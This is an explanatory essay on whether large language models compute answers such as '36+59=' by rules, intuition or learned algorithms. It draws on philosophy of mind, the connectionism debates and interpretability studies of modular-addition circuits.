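# Intuition, Rules and Understanding in Large Language Models

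## What the question asks

A large language model is a neural network, a computing system that learns from examples. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text, and usually train it further to answer questions and to reason. Nobody programs a method of addition into it. Yet given the text "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, outputs "95" with no written working. People tend to explain such an answer in one of three ways. The model may apply the rule of addition. It may follow a procedure it learned in training, which may look nothing like the school method. Or it may resemble a practised person, who simply sees that the answer is 95 and could not report any steps.

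These descriptions overlap. A practised adult's quick answer presumably comes from some procedure in the brain, and a procedure that a model learns in training might turn out to be the school rule. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model it studied adds by running several partial calculations in parallel, rather than by using a memorised table of sums or longhand addition with carrying. Whether that counts as following a rule or as intuition depends on how "rule" and "intuition" are defined, and each word has several meanings.

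### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. Some models take in 36 as one token and others as a 3 and a 6. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs x by stored numbers w, the weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function f to the total:

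output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Another component, attention, moves information between positions in the text, so the computation at the "=" can depend on both 36 and 59. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far. One run from input to those probabilities is called a forward pass. The system then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

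Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that training sets a model's weights through an optimisation program, which adjusts them slightly after each example to reduce the error in prediction and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. They warn against the "redescription fallacy" of concluding that, because training rewarded a model for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The training objective explains what shaped the weights but doesn't settle what procedure they now carry out.

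Because the network reads back its own output, it can also write intermediate steps ("6+9=15, carry 1") and use them in later passes. This written reasoning, called chain of thought, lets models solve serial problems that they cannot solve in a single forward pass. However, the written steps are not necessarily the ones that produced the answer.

### How researchers look inside

During a forward pass, every neuron outputs a number called its activation, which researchers can record and alter. The least invasive method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but it may not affect the network's output.

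To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see how its output changes. In ablation, they switch off or erase part of that activity. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to subjects. Researchers can also swap activations between prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". They then suppressed the internal features that represented Texas and activated features for California, which they had identified from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model now output "Sacramento", which is hard to explain if it had merely memorised the original sentence. Researchers call the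 set of parts that causes such a behaviour a circuit.

The method's limits affect any conclusions drawn from it. Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps in a simplified replacement for the model before testing them in the model itself. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe come from that quarter. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also judges that such methods are still far from explaining everything models do. Finding a circuit for one sum is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence about how the model handles other sums.

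### What "rule-governed" can mean

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished between rules that *fit* behavior and rules that *guide* it, a distinction that carries over easily to arithmetic. He imagined two grammars of English that have different rules but pick out exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one grammar, boys at another school learn from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, though neither guides them.

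Behaviour is rule-describable if it fits a rule, whether or not anything inside the system represents that rule. The motion of a falling stone, for example, fits the law of falling bodies. Guidance in Quine's strict sense requires an explicit rule that a person knows, can state and acts on.

Anyone can test whether a model's answers fit a rule without looking inside the model. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on GPT-4, a model from 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. No rule for counting would produce that difference. Passing a test is less informative than failing one, because any finite set of correct sums fits both addition and infinitely many other rules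 that give the same answers on that set but different answers elsewhere.

The linguist Noam Chomsky held that speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state. This case falls between fitting and guidance, and it matters a great deal for language models. Quine distrusted it and asked what evidence could show that a speaker implicitly follows one grammar rather than another with identical results. King says in *Quine and Chomsky* that Chomsky is generally thought to have answered this challenge, but King disagrees. The challenge looks easier to meet with a neural network, because two procedures with the same outputs can respond differently when someone changes an intermediate step. If a model adds 36 and 59 by carrying a 1 into the tens column, erasing the carry should change the answer from 95 to 85, but a model that reaches 95 by another method has no carry to erase.

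Some philosophers think that no evidence of this sort could be enough. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to argue that correctness belongs to a practice in which people challenge and correct one another, and that no fact about an isolated system makes it part of that practice. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), which concerns artificial agents that develop their own signalling code, holds that whether the agents "follow" a rule or merely "accord with" it depends on one's philosophy, but that the structural facts are the same either way. Those facts are enough for finding out how a model adds, while Fenoglio's argument bears on whether the model can be said to "follow" a rule when it does so.

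A system can also be rule-governed in a much weaker sense, if its parts obey rules. Every language model is, because its neurons multiply and add exactly as the formula specifies, whether the output is a correct sum, a wrong one or a poem. A brain may well be too, if its cells obey physical laws. Alan Turing (1950) separated "rules of conduct", such as stopping at red lights, which a person can consciously act on, from "laws of behaviour", which are laws of nature applied to a person's body, such as that he will squeak if pinched. He suspected that people had confused the two when they argued that humans are not machines because no set of rules covers human conduct. The laws that govern a system's parts may not be apparent from its behaviour. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict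 its replies to new numbers from its earlier replies.

A model "only follows rules" in the sense that all its parts do, and this would be true whether it recalled the answer, calculated it or guessed.

### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels of description that show where the disagreement lies, using a cash register as his example. The computational level covers what the machine works out and why. For a cash register, this is the theory of addition, which guarantees, as Ku and colleagues note, that the order of items at the checkout does not change the bill. The algorithmic level covers the procedure. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describes this as adding the least significant digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The implementation level covers the wires and transistors.

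The procedure depends on how the system represents numbers. The University of Basel's *Towards a Computational Model of Reality* lists Arabic, binary and Roman numerals as options, and carrying a ten makes no sense in Roman numerals. The material can vary freely. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, gives as examples Python code on a laptop, C++ on a PC and a person sorting index cards by hand.

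The dispute over "36+59=" is about the algorithm, which sits between the computational level, where rules describe the behaviour, and the implementation, where the parts obey rules. Neither of those levels determines the algorithm, because many procedures yield the same sums and the same hardware can run any of them. As Ku and colleagues stress, nobody specified a language model's algorithm in advance. Training produced it, and researchers have to discover it.

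To explain what would make an algorithm rule-like, Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Some computations are content-specific, like a disposition to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Others work the same way whatever the content, as when one infers Q from "if P then Q" and P. A memorised answer to 36+59 is content-specific, while column addition applies one method to all digits. Many mechanisms could fall between these, such as a step that handles every pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9 but no other sums.

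### What "intuition" can mean

"Intuition" is the less clear term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) records an account, favoured by many psychologists, on which an intuition is a belief that someone forms without consciously inferring it from another belief. In people, one can roughly test for this by timing responses and asking about steps. The account is too broad for machines, because if a system has no consciousness, it makes no conscious inferences, and anything it can be said to believe counts as an intuition. A narrower definition works better for models, on which intuition means reaching a judgment quickly and without explicit steps, through learned sensitivity to patterns. One can check for this by observing the system from outside or examining its mechanism, without first deciding whether it experiences anything. Intuition in this sense is compatible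 with an algorithm, since a model may follow a definite internal procedure to produce an answer in one forward pass, without writing out any steps.

The word "intuition" also covers expert skill. The psychologist Gary Klein studied people with long experience, such as neonatal nurses who judge that an infant has sepsis and firefighters who judge which way a fire will go, without deliberately weighing the options. These judgments come to the expert all at once, and in that respect they are experiences. They are skilled because they are right, which an observer can check against what happens to the infant or the fire. Whether such skill consists of rules that have become automatic is a separate dispute. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that it does not.

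Philosophers often use "intuition" differently, to mean a proposition's *seeming true*. George Bealer's example is one of de Morgan's laws, for instance that "not both A and B" amounts to "not A, or not B". At first it may seem neither true nor false, but after a moment's reflection it just seems true. Bealer calls this a genuine kind of conscious episode. It can outlast disbelief, just as one line in an optical illusion still looks longer after one has measured both. Intuition in this sense implies experience, and there is no known outside test for it. A model's output of "that seems true to me" is not such a test, because people write sentences like that all the time. But philosophers disagree about whether these episodes exist. David Lewis held that intuitions are simply opinions, and Timothy Williamson reports finding in himself only a conscious inclination to believe. One could test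 a machine for a tendency to accept a proposition.

Mathematicians use "intuition" to mean a feel for what will work, such as which conjecture is probably true or which line of attack is worth a month of work. They may describe it as something vivid, but one can test it without settling whether it is, by writing down the hunches and comparing them with later proofs.

### Why understanding is a separate question

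Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. "36+=59" breaks the rules of syntax. "36+59=94" follows them, as "36+59=95" does, but it is false because of what the numerals stand for. Turing similarly distinguished a machine's "error of functioning", which is a breakdown, from an "error of conclusion", such as typing a false equation, which can arise only once someone attaches a meaning to the output.

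Anyone who knows the single-digit sums and how to carry can do column addition correctly by attending only to the shapes of the digits, without thinking about what they mean. A pocket calculator does it without attending to anything. John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols can never amount to understanding them starts from this difference between getting the right answer and knowing what the symbols mean.

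In people, whether an answer comes by rule or by intuition varies independently of whether they understand what it means. A clerk following printed instructions for unfamiliar numerals can apply an explicit rule without knowing that the marks are numbers, while a bookkeeper may apply the same rule and know why carrying works. Similarly, a child can recite "seven eights are fifty-six" as a jingle without understanding it, while a shopkeeper who totals two prices at a glance knows what the total is for. Finding the school algorithm or a collection of shortcuts inside a model would therefore not settle whether it understands addition.

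The procedure may still count as evidence of reasoning, but how much depends on what reasoning requires. Paul Boghossian, whose view Millière and Buckner discuss, requires that a reasoner take the premises to justify the conclusion. A diagram of the model's circuits would not by itself show that. On the more permissive accounts that Millière and Buckner describe, reasoning requires only general procedures that respond to the structure of a problem, and the circuits are the right place to look for those.

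## Whether skill consists of rules

Since the 1960s, AI researchers and their philosophical critics have argued about whether a skill is a set of rules that have become automatic. They argued mostly about chess and grammar, and people now apply the terms of that dispute to language models.

### The symbolic programme

Early AI research mostly treated thinking as calculation with symbols. Newell and Simon gave this idea its best-known form in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They proposed that a "physical symbol system" is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Such a system is a machine that stores symbols, builds them into larger expressions and runs processes that change those expressions. In the passage that Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* quotes, "necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will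 turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organised to be generally intelligent.

The programme covered skill as well as deliberate thought. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) calls the traditional assumption "unconscious rule interpretation", meaning that fluent speakers and expert physicists follow rules much like a beginner's without being aware of it. On this view, an adult who answers "95" at once still carries the 1, but too quickly to notice.

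### Dreyfus's five stages

Hubert Dreyfus began attacking this assumption in 1964, during a summer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, later developed an account of how adults learn skills. Stuart Dreyfus (2004) explains it in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, using examples from driving and chess.

A novice follows rules about features that anyone can recognise. The driver shifts to second gear when the speedometer points to 10, and the chess player exchanges pieces whenever the captured ones are worth more than the lost ones. These rules soon fail. The car stalls if the driver follows the rule on a hill, and an opponent can set a trap by giving up a valuable piece. The advanced beginner learns from examples to recognise things that have no precise definition, such as the sound of a racing engine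 or a weakened king's side. By the stage of competence, the learner recognises too many such things to attend to them all, so they choose a plan that determines what to ignore, and they feel responsible when it goes wrong.

A proficient driver who enters a curve in the rain feels at once that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake. An expert lifts a foot off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount without having to decide. Dreyfus concludes that a beginner calculates with rules and facts like a programmed computer, whereas an expert normally sees what to do "without recourse to rules".

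His most striking evidence is an experiment with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played a series of games at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second, and he more than held his own. This is good evidence that strong play does not depend on conscious analysis, at least for one player at that speed. It provides little evidence about unconscious rules, since a rule that runs without attention would also survive the distraction.

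In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) concede that no argument in principle shows that the brain doesn't store experience as abstract rules, but they say there is "not a shred of experimental evidence" that it does. They also cite research on a logic puzzle in which people chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". When the task used arbitrary symbols, 7 of 24 people chose correctly. When the same people played postal workers checking that sealed letters carried enough postage, 22 did. People applying a general rule of logic should have done equally well on both tasks. But a narrower rule, such as "check the stamps on sealed letters", would explain the result as well as the absence of rules would.

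The two camps therefore disagreed partly about the burden of proof. The orderliness of skilled behaviour, which defenders of unconscious rules could cite, is weak evidence on its own. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* quotes a rule that cyclists apparently conform to: turn the handlebars so that the curvature of your path is proportional to your angle of unbalance divided by the square of your speed. Hardly any cyclists could state this rule, and conforming to it does not show that their brains represent it.

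### The argument about chess

People have often misreported what Hubert Dreyfus said about chess. In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, the cognitive scientist Ron Sun (2024) writes that Dreyfus predicted computers would never defeat the best human players. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, examined Dreyfus's 1965 report for RAND and his later replies, and concluded that he did not hold this view. In the report, he wrote that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and he recognised that chess meets this condition. But he also classed chess as an "uncomputable" game, one that computers could not master in practice. Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasoning as an argument by elimination.

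A computer might play chess by tracing every possible continuation. Claude Shannon, who wrote an early paper on computer chess, estimated that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, and that a machine running at one megahertz would need 10⁹⁰ years to work through them. Even much faster machines would take far too long.

A computer might instead use a shortcut that makes searching unnecessary, as one can in nim. In this game, players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several rows, and whoever takes the last match wins. To find the winning move, write the size of each row in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Rows of 3, 4 and 5 matches give:

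011
100
101

The left and right columns each contain two 1s, but the middle column contains only one. Taking two matches from the row of three leaves 001, 100 and 101, which makes every count even. Any move the opponent makes will leave some count odd, and the first player can always make them all even again, until no matches are left. Nimrod, a computer exhibited at the 1951 Festival of Britain, played this way without looking ahead. Nobody has found a comparable formula for chess, although Martin and Williams note that Dreyfus gave no general argument that none exists.

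Shannon himself proposed searching selectively, using rules of thumb to discard pointless moves and look further ahead along the forceful ones. Programmers would get these rules from good players. Dreyfus thought this would fail because a rule such as "don't give up your queen for a pawn" holds only when other things are equal, and part of expertise is knowing when they aren't. If that knowledge doesn't consist of rules, programmers can't obtain it as rules by interviewing grandmasters.

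IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did search selectively, but it also used a method that Martin and Williams think Dreyfus had overlooked. It held records of 700,000 past games by grandmasters. When a position in the match had occurred in one of those games, the program checked which move the player had made and how the game ended. It also weighed how often players had chosen the move and how highly those players ranked, then gave a bonus to moves that scored well. Sometimes it played such a move without searching. Because the recorded moves were the results of expert judgment, the program could draw on that judgment even though no expert had put it into words.

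Martin and Williams add that it would not be far wrong to call this store of games an early "large language model". That is a stretch as a description of the mechanism, because this part of Deep Blue worked only when a position had occurred before, whereas a language model has to respond to text that nobody has written before, and does so using weights rather than a searchable archive. The comparison is much better as an account of where the skill comes from, since both systems learn from what skilled people did without needing them to explain how. Dreyfus's claim that experts cannot state their knowledge as rules may therefore be true without limiting what a machine can do.

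### Smolensky's intuitive processor

The Dreyfuses focused on what expertise is not and said little about the mechanism behind it. Smolensky proposed a mechanism based on the artificial neural networks of the 1980s, an approach called connectionism.

He distinguished two "virtual machines" in the mind. The conscious rule interpreter carries out instructions step by step, such as a recipe or the school method of addition. Its rules are in words, so people can share them, check one another's results and follow them with hardly any experience of the subject. The intuitive processor handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and most other skilled performance. Its knowledge is private and not fully reliable, and it depends on long experience. Learning a skill largely means moving work from the interpreter to the intuitive processor.

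Smolensky then denied that the intuitive processor runs the same sort of program as the interpreter. In his account, its state is a long list of numbers, one for each unit in a network, and its knowledge consists of the strengths of the connections between units. A concept such as "carry" would be a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit would also be part of many other patterns. Exact laws exist only for the individual units, so any description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or only approximately true.

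So "she adds the units and carries the 1" may describe a practised adult quite well without being an exact account of anything she does. Smolensky admitted that he was proposing this hypothesis, not proving it, and he expected a substantial test to be at least a decade away. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and a leading advocate of formal logic in the field, wrote in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987) that a level between symbols and neurons was plausible enough to be worth exploring, especially where intuition is important.

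### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The best-known reply to the connectionists was Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which argued that thought is *systematic*, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Any English speaker who can say "John loves the girl" can also say "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising a huge phrase book might well be able to say only one of them, because each entry can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that speakers must build sentences out of parts, and that mental processes must respond to how the parts fit together. They saw no reason why one ability should bring the other in a network that merely associates inputs with outputs.

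This presents connectionists with a dilemma, which McLaughlin (2009) describes in *Systematicity redux*. If networks cannot explain systematic thought, connectionism is not an adequate theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a system of structured symbols, connectionism only describes the hardware that the symbolic system runs on and is not an alternative to the symbolic theory. Smolensky likewise wrote that it would be a "genuine defeat" for the research programme he was defending if networks turned out to be mere implementations of exact symbolic programs.

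The symbolic theory that Fodor and Pylyshyn defended requires structured representations and processes that respond to the structure. It doesn't require the mind to consult explicit rules, and they thought it a mistake to attack the theory on the assumption that it does, because a machine can have a rule built into how it works without storing a statement of it. They also pointed out that exact rules can produce uneven behaviour when they interact with limited memory or noise. Errors alone therefore don't show that a system lacks a rule, although some patterns of error are hard to explain this way. For instance, limited memory would not explain why GPT-4 counted 30 letters so much better than 29.

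Fodor and Pylyshyn also used addition as an example. Everyone makes mistakes with long sums, but pencil and paper improve people's results without teaching them anything new about addition, so their knowledge seems to cover an unlimited number of sums. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network cannot have this kind of ability, because giving it more memory means adding units, which changes the network itself. Language models partly escape this objection because they can gain memory by writing out their working and reading it back, which leaves their weights unchanged. This memory is limited by how much text the model can take in.

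### The English past tense

The past tense of English verbs became the standard test of these positions because it combines an obvious rule with about two hundred exceptions. Most verbs add "-ed", but "go" becomes "went" and "sing" becomes "sang". Children often say "went" at first, then "goed" for a while, as if they had discovered the rule and were overusing it.

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn the sounds of a verb's root into the sounds of its past tense. As Smolensky describes it, the network had no units for words such as "go" and instead represented each verb as a pattern over many fine-grained features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". The same connections produced both "walked" and "went", and at one point in training the network made errors like "goed". Fodor and Pylyshyn quote Rumelhart's view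 that a single process of many small interactions could produce both the rule-like cases and the exceptions. If so, English speakers conform to the "-ed" rule without having it stored in their heads.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique. They argued that regular verbs follow a real rule, which adds the ending to any verb stem whatever it sounds like, and that irregular forms are stored in memory. They pointed out that a network that receives only sounds must give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, but people say "rang" and "wrung". The network also produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail", which no speaker would say and which a rule for adding "-ed" would have prevented. The "goed" stage was due in large part to the training schedule, since the researchers had started with ten common verbs, mostly irregular, and then added hundreds of mostly regular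 ones all at once.

These were serious faults, but several came from the model's particular design. A network that also received information about meaning could tell "ring" from "wring", and later networks had layers between input and output that this one lacked. Pinker and Prince had a stronger case when they asked for a process that works on any verb, since speakers can inflect a verb that resembles nothing they have heard before. Ordinary verbs could not settle the matter, because both accounts predict "walked" and "went". The speed and ease of speech could not settle it either. Sun cites Pinker and Prince for the point that producing language requires symbol processing even though it is largely implicit, so a process can be intuitive to the speaker and still apply a rule.

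### What language models change

Language models descend from the connectionists' networks. In the early 2020s, researchers were still arguing over whether such systems could handle symbols properly. Browning and LeCun describe the two sides in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, written when OpenAI's GPT-3 was a leading model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus held that developers must build in the ability to manipulate symbols, while the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others held that a network can learn it. A common example was the image generator DALL-E, which, when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, sometimes attached the right features to the wrong things, drawing a pink beagle or putting the harness on the squirrel.

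Tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to recombine known parts in new ways, are designed to measure this failing. A large model's training data may include almost any construction, so researchers usually train smaller networks on artificial languages and hold back certain combinations for the test. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers, the type of network behind current language models, scored almost perfectly when they had to put a familiar word into a familiar structure, but failed almost completely when the structure was new, for instance when phrases nested more deeply than in training. These failures seemed to strongly support Fodor and Pylyshyn, but later researchers traced some of them to quirks in how the tests encoded meaning, and the networks did significantly better once those quirks were removed.

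Millière and Buckner also discuss an influential 2023 experiment in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small, randomly generated languages, so that it had to work out each language's rules from a few examples. It matched human accuracy on new instructions and made some typically human mistakes. Critics found that it failed on trivial variations and could not handle more repetitions than it had seen in training. Whether these failures count against the network depends on whether it is compared with an ideal symbol system, which would not make them, or with people, who are not perfectly systematic either. Still, it would be surprising if people shared this limit on repetition.

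Evidence from inside the networks is harder to dismiss as surface imitation. A rule such as "if x loves y, then y is loved by x" works for any x and y, so a system that applies it must keep track of who currently fills each place. This is called variable binding. According to Millière and Buckner, researchers have found language models doing it on specific tasks by means of "binding IDs". When a text mentions Ann in Paris and Bob in Rome, the model in effect adds one tag to its representations of Ann and Paris and a different tag to those of Bob and Rome:

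Ann + tag₁, Paris + tag₁; Bob + tag₂, Rome + tag₂

The tags are lists of numbers, and "adding" means ordinary addition of one list to another. The same tags could link any person to any city, so the mechanism is more general than a stored association between Ann and Paris. In transformers trained on artificial tasks, other researchers have identified circuits that use the network's internal space as a kind of addressable memory.

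These findings refute the claim that networks can only associate one thing with another. They don't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose dilemma allows for a network that succeeds by implementing a symbol system. Binding IDs serve some of the functions of symbols, but they do so through sums of numbers, and Millière and Buckner say it is still debated whether this amounts to the classical architecture. Smolensky's position hasn't been refuted so far either. He predicted that descriptions at the level of concepts would be partial and approximate. Lindsey and colleagues' tracing of "Texas" through Claude 3.5 Haiku was both, although better methods may yet produce exact descriptions.

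Newell and Simon's hypothesis is difficult to test against these models because it requires only that an intelligent system prove *on analysis* to be a symbol system. If binding IDs are enough to make a model a symbol system, language models confirm the hypothesis. But if any useful pattern of numbers can count as a symbol, the hypothesis excludes very little.

### A symbolic partner, or a body

Sun argues instead that language models correspond to human intuition, which he describes as associative, sensitive to statistical patterns and free of step-by-step control. He cites experiments in which models, much like people, reasoned more accurately when the logically correct conclusion was also believable. The people who did better with envelopes than with abstract cards showed a similar dependence on content. Sun amends the Dreyfuses' claim to say that *symbolic* computation cannot capture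 intuition, but language models can.

Sun thinks that explicit reasoning needs a separate, symbolic component. His architecture, Clarion, has a neural network at the lower level and explicit rules at the upper level, with each upper-level concept linked to a pattern in the network. The system can extract rules from what the network has learned, and it can also train the network on rules until applying them becomes automatic. He proposes using language models as the lower level. He accepts that they might one day do all the symbolic work, but he would still keep the levels separate, because people can inspect and control explicit rules much more easily than a network's weights.

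That last reason is a good one for engineers, but it is not evidence about how models work. The behavioural similarities also do not show that a model reaches its answers by association. Binding IDs suggest that a model's quick answers may involve fairly general mechanisms. Sun's claim that models lacked rigorous reasoning also rested on studies from 2024 and earlier, and models have become much better at it since. His remaining claim, that intuition and explicit reasoning should be separate systems, is questionable because a model can write out its own reasoning.

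Followers of Dreyfus can object that Sun concedes too much to machines. In the five-stage model, learners get past competence only if they care how things turn out. Joy and remorse strengthen the ways of seeing that worked and weaken those that didn't, until learners no longer need rules. Stuart Dreyfus cites Patricia Benner's finding that student nurses who avoided emotional involvement stopped improving and eventually burned out. He also repeats the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that chess machines are good at attaining their goal but "do not give a damn" about winning. In *What Can Computers Do Now?*, a 2024 reassessment of Hubert Dreyfus's critique, Schuering and Schmid reach a broadly similar verdict on language models and on systems that combine networks with rules. They think these systems come close to displaying the abilities Dreyfus said computers would lack, but only as impostors,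 because the systems predict what to do without knowing what they are doing.

The argument from prediction commits the redescription fallacy. The argument from involvement is better, but Benner's nurses show at most that *people* need to care to become experts. In Dreyfus's own account, feelings matter because they strengthen successful responses and weaken unsuccessful ones. Training does the same to a network's responses by adjusting its weights, whether or not the network feels anything. A Dreyfusian could answer that caring is part of skill, not just a way of acquiring it. That is plausible for nursing, where much of the job is noticing what matters to a patient, and a body clearly helps a driver, who feels excessive speed through the seat. But caring is a much less plausible part of adding 36 and 59, since the answer is 95 whether or not anyone cares.

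## Adding by rotation: the case for a learned algorithm

The best-understood networks that add are small ones trained only on modular addition, in which counting starts again after a fixed limit, as on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Because the number of problems is finite, researchers can leave some out of training and later test a network on every problem, which shows whether it has learned more than a table of answers.

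### Angles in place of numbers

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

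By examining the network's weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out a procedure with three steps. First, the network turns each number a into an angle wa, which it stores as a cosine and a sine. The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so adding 1 to the number always turns the angle by the same amount. Second, the network finds the cosine and sine of the combined angle, as in school trigonometry:

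cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Sums of 113 or more need no special treatment, because the angle just goes past a full turn. Third, the network gives every candidate answer c a score, adding up one cosine for each frequency it uses:

score(c) = Σ cos(w(a+b−c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. At the correct c, every cosine in the sum reaches this maximum.

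One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but with k = 1 the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5, while the answer one too high scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2.

A formula can match a network's behaviour without describing its method, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the formula by altering the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies sharply raised the error, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it. They then replaced the network's actual scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which cut the error on unseen problems to about a fifth. The network's departures from the formula therefore seem to have been noise, since the replacement should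 have raised the error if the network had been using some other method that the cosines only resembled.

They also tracked how the procedure developed. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the rotation mechanism grew, although accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. The memorised answers faded only after that, under weight decay, a training pressure that keeps weights small. Without this or a similar pressure, the network never grokked. So for thousands of passes, the network scored perfectly on the training problems by using a changing mixture of stored answers and a general method.

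Multiplication looked much messier than addition at first, because networks trained on it seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how researchers analysed the networks. The network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does, by replacing each number with an exponent. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, and looks up the fifth power, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, the network's activity reduced to a few frequencies. A mechanism that looks complicated may therefore be a simple procedure that becomes visible when its inputs are arranged differently.

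### The Clock and the Pizza

In 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can add by rotation in two ways. One, which they called the Clock, is the procedure described above. Its second step multiplies numbers derived from a by numbers derived from b, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism. The other, the Pizza, takes the point halfway between the positions of a and b on the circle.

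On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 3 lies in the direction of half past two, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 4. All pairs that add up to 5 have midpoints on one line through the centre, although some, such as 11 and 6, fall on the opposite side. The network can find the line by using absolute values, which ignore the side. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and this affects the score at each frequency:

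Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a network using only this circle could not tell a sum of 8 from a sum of 10.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the two procedures apart. They trained two networks on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention held constant. In the constant-attention network, the right answer's score depended strongly on the difference between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they removed all but one of that network's circles, its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences and to 32.8% overall. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on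 another. The Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in the single-circle scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't vary with the difference.

Both networks had learned the task, so their answers alone could not distinguish them. They resemble Quine's Danish schoolboys, except that researchers could examine how the networks worked. There were also other solutions. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that mastered the task arranged the numbers in circles, and the procedures of the others are less well understood.

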